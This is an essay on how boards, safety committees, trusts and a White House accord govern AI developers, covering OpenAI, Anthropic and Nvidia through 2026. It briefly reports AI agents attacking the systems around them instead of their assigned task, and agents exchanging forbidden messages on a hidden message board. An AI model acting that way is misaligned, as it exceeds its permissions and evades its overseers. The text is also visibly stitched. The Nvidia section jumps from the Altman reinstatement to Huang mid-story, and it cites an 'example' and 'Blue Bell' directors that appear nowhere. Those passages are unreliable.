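Boards can find out much more about their companies than governments can. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, of whether models would attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and the newer Astra never did. OpenAI's directors could have asked for those results as soon as they existed, while the public had to wait until the company decided to publish them.

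Companies can also act faster. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. No court or agency could do this in an hour, and neither could a board, because directors work part-time and meet occasionally. The board's job is to decide in advance who may stop the work and to check afterwards that they did. This check matters because staff may not stop, as happened before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board and let the test continue.

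A board can also dismiss a chief executive without proving that the executive broke the law, whereas a regulator normally needs evidence of a violation. But directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, later said that the directors learned of the launch from Twitter.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

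In November 2023, OpenAI's board was about as free of shareholder pressure as a board can be. It governed a non-profit that controlled the business and whose legal purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

When four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, they gave few details and hardly any warning to Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many also had a financial reason to want the crisis over, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Within five days, Altman was on his way back and three of the four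 directors were leaving the board.

Altman's dismissal was not a clear test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's summary, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, that they had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him and not because they were worried about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. But the case does show that legal authority gives a board little power when the staff can all leave for a competitor. The directors might have kept more support if they had published a detailed explanation.

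### The safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) lists Altman among the committee's leaders, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own projects. That September, the company announced that the committee would become independent, without Altman, and would be able to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*).

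In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the business, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, along with the power to appoint and remove all its directors. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed Delaware and California not to object. They obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the company's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
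- The safety committee belongs to the foundation, and it can order safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the Group's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, must have no seat on the Group's board.

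The first condition is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations. Under it, directors of the $50 billion firm in the example could not count the $300 million gain at all when judging whether the model was safe to release. The conditions also give public officials a way to hold OpenAI to its purpose, while the public benefit statute leaves that to shareholders.

Enforcement will be hard, though. An attorney general can read the minutes but can't easily tell whether directors who talked only about the mission were also thinking about revenue. The foundation owns far more than the 2% it would need to sue the Group's directors, but most of its own directors could also sit on the Group's board. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on general state laws.

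### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors, but they own no other shares in the company. Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority of the board. The trustees can therefore replace directors who neglect the company's public purpose, but they cannot veto the release of a model themselves. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic and some of its larger long-term shareholders can sue to enforce the trust, but the public cannot.

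In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safeguards. It dropped this promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026, which said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but competitors were always likely to carry on, and the promise was valuable mainly because Anthropic had said it would pause anyway.

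Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed its own rule, the board decided to drop the promise and the trustees knew beforehand. The trustees may have lacked the power to prevent it, or they may have agreed that the new policy was better for the public. Either way, nobody outside the company could have made Anthropic keep a voluntary promise that it had openly withdrawn.

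OpenAI has loosened its commitments too. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its risk thresholds and safeguards, choosing instead to handle political misuse through its rules for users. It also reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. ARI has an interest in making this claim because it campaigns for binding rules, but the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with it.

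### Who decided to pause in 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in the second half of 2026. In its announcements, it gave detailed technical reasons but said very little about who made the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What the published record shows about who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The earlier policy required board approval, after consulting the trust |
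| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that does not meet its new security rules | "We"; no mention of the board or its safety committee |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest run on hold | "We"; no mention of either |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | "We"; no mention of either |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | An executive explains the decision |

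The first pause came after staff decided they could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow down until it had suitable safeguards.

Under the 2025 version of the framework, a group of senior staff advises, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Management therefore probably ordered the August pauses and the restart. The safety committee may have been involved, but OpenAI's announcements do not show that it was. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks similar. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes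 only an executive, head of safety systems Saachi Jain, who said the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it releases to users.

These decisions were expensive. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. This is good evidence that managers sometimes choose safety over speed without an order from a government or, as far as outsiders can tell, from their board.

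The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI's managers will pause again. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and then judged that its own safeguards were good enough for release. It is also rewriting the framework. Managers can restart what they pause, and the large run was on hold for only ten days after the company announced the delay. The pauses also came while the company was facing intense criticism over the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although OpenAI's announcement the same day gave the breach as one of two reasons for the work.

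Anthropic responded differently at first. In mid-August it said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month it disclosed that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both have elaborate governance, but outsiders could mostly learn how they reached their decisions only afterwards, from the companies themselves.

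### Nvidia and the president

A board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the decision last. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days, OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

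President Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, and on 23 November the board unanimously did so. Mint's *Nvidia Board decided to reinstate Jensen Huang on Sunday* cites a Bloomberg report that the directors settled the matter within hours and left the interim chief executive out of the discussions. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (2026).

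The board said the government had convinced it that Huang's return posed no national security risk, and Trump wrote that officials had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. The board also had business reasons to take him back. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned, and many employees and investors had signed a petition for his return. A Delaware court would probably treat the reversal as a business judgement. But the board had not finished its own investigation, and it had already known about the fall in value and the petition when it refused to take him back six days earlier.

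Some governance experts blame the reversal on the directors' long service. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) quotes Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School, who would limit directors to eight years. Five of Nvidia's ten directors had served longer, four of them since the 1990s. The lead independent director came from Nvidia's longtime law firm. But the newer directors voted the same way as the longer-serving ones both times, so long service alone does not explain the reversal.

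Nvidia's board was independent enough of Huang to let him go, but it was less independent of the government, which decides which chips the company may sell to China. Stock exchange rules require most directors to be independent, but they define independence by a director's ties to the company, not by the company's dependence on the president. An AI developer that needs government contracts, or informal permission to release its models, could face the same pressure. Its directors might then release or withhold a model for reasons that have little to do with safety.

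### The White House accord

Nvidia also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not name elections or manipulation as dangers.

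On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

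No agency supervises the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not define an independent auditor, require companies to publish the audits, or specify what the committee should do if an auditor finds something serious. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common method of testing. The companies have promised to meet and develop standards, so for now they will help write the rules for their own audits. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm, giving it a narrow task and filing the report.

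Other laws could still give the accord some force. If a company falsely claimed to have had an independent audit, state attorneys general could sue it for misleading the public, and investors might be able to sue too. The audits may also create evidence. Once a committee has a written warning that the company is breaking a safety law, directors who ignore it risk a claim under the second part of the *Caremark* duty. Directors may therefore prefer auditors who put very little in writing.

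The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### What would give a board committee force

American law already has a stronger model, the audit committee that checks a listed company's accounts. Congress rewrote the rules for these committees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. A former dean of Stanford's business school, who was also an accounting professor, chaired Enron's audit committee, but the committee relied on what managers and a friendly auditor told it.

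Every member of an audit committee must now be independent and may not take consulting fees from the company. An AI safety committee would need at least these rules and some protection against dismissal. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who blocks a release. A law could require the company to give a regulator its reasons whenever it removed a committee member, though this would not stop a controlling shareholder from removing one.

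The committee would also need its own staff. An audit committee can hire advisers at the company's expense, and the outside auditor reports to it rather than to the chief executive. A safety committee would need engineers who can read test logs and run tests themselves. Otherwise its members, like the directors of Blue Bell, will know only what managers choose to show them.

A duty to report to a regulator would matter most to outsiders, because a regulator does not answer to shareholders. Company audits again offer a precedent. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act that managers have not dealt with, it must report this to the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must. An AI law could copy this procedure for dangerous models, but first give the board a short deadline to fix the problem. The FRONTIER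 Act's licensed verifiers would have a similar duty, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

Reporting duties may lead managers to discourage staff from writing down warnings that a regulator would read. Protecting whistleblowers partly offsets this. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

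California's frontier AI law now bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports and give directors a summary every quarter, so the board can hear from staff without going through the chief executive. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed agents exchanging forbidden messages would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking the law, but not if she believes only that it is doing something dangerous.
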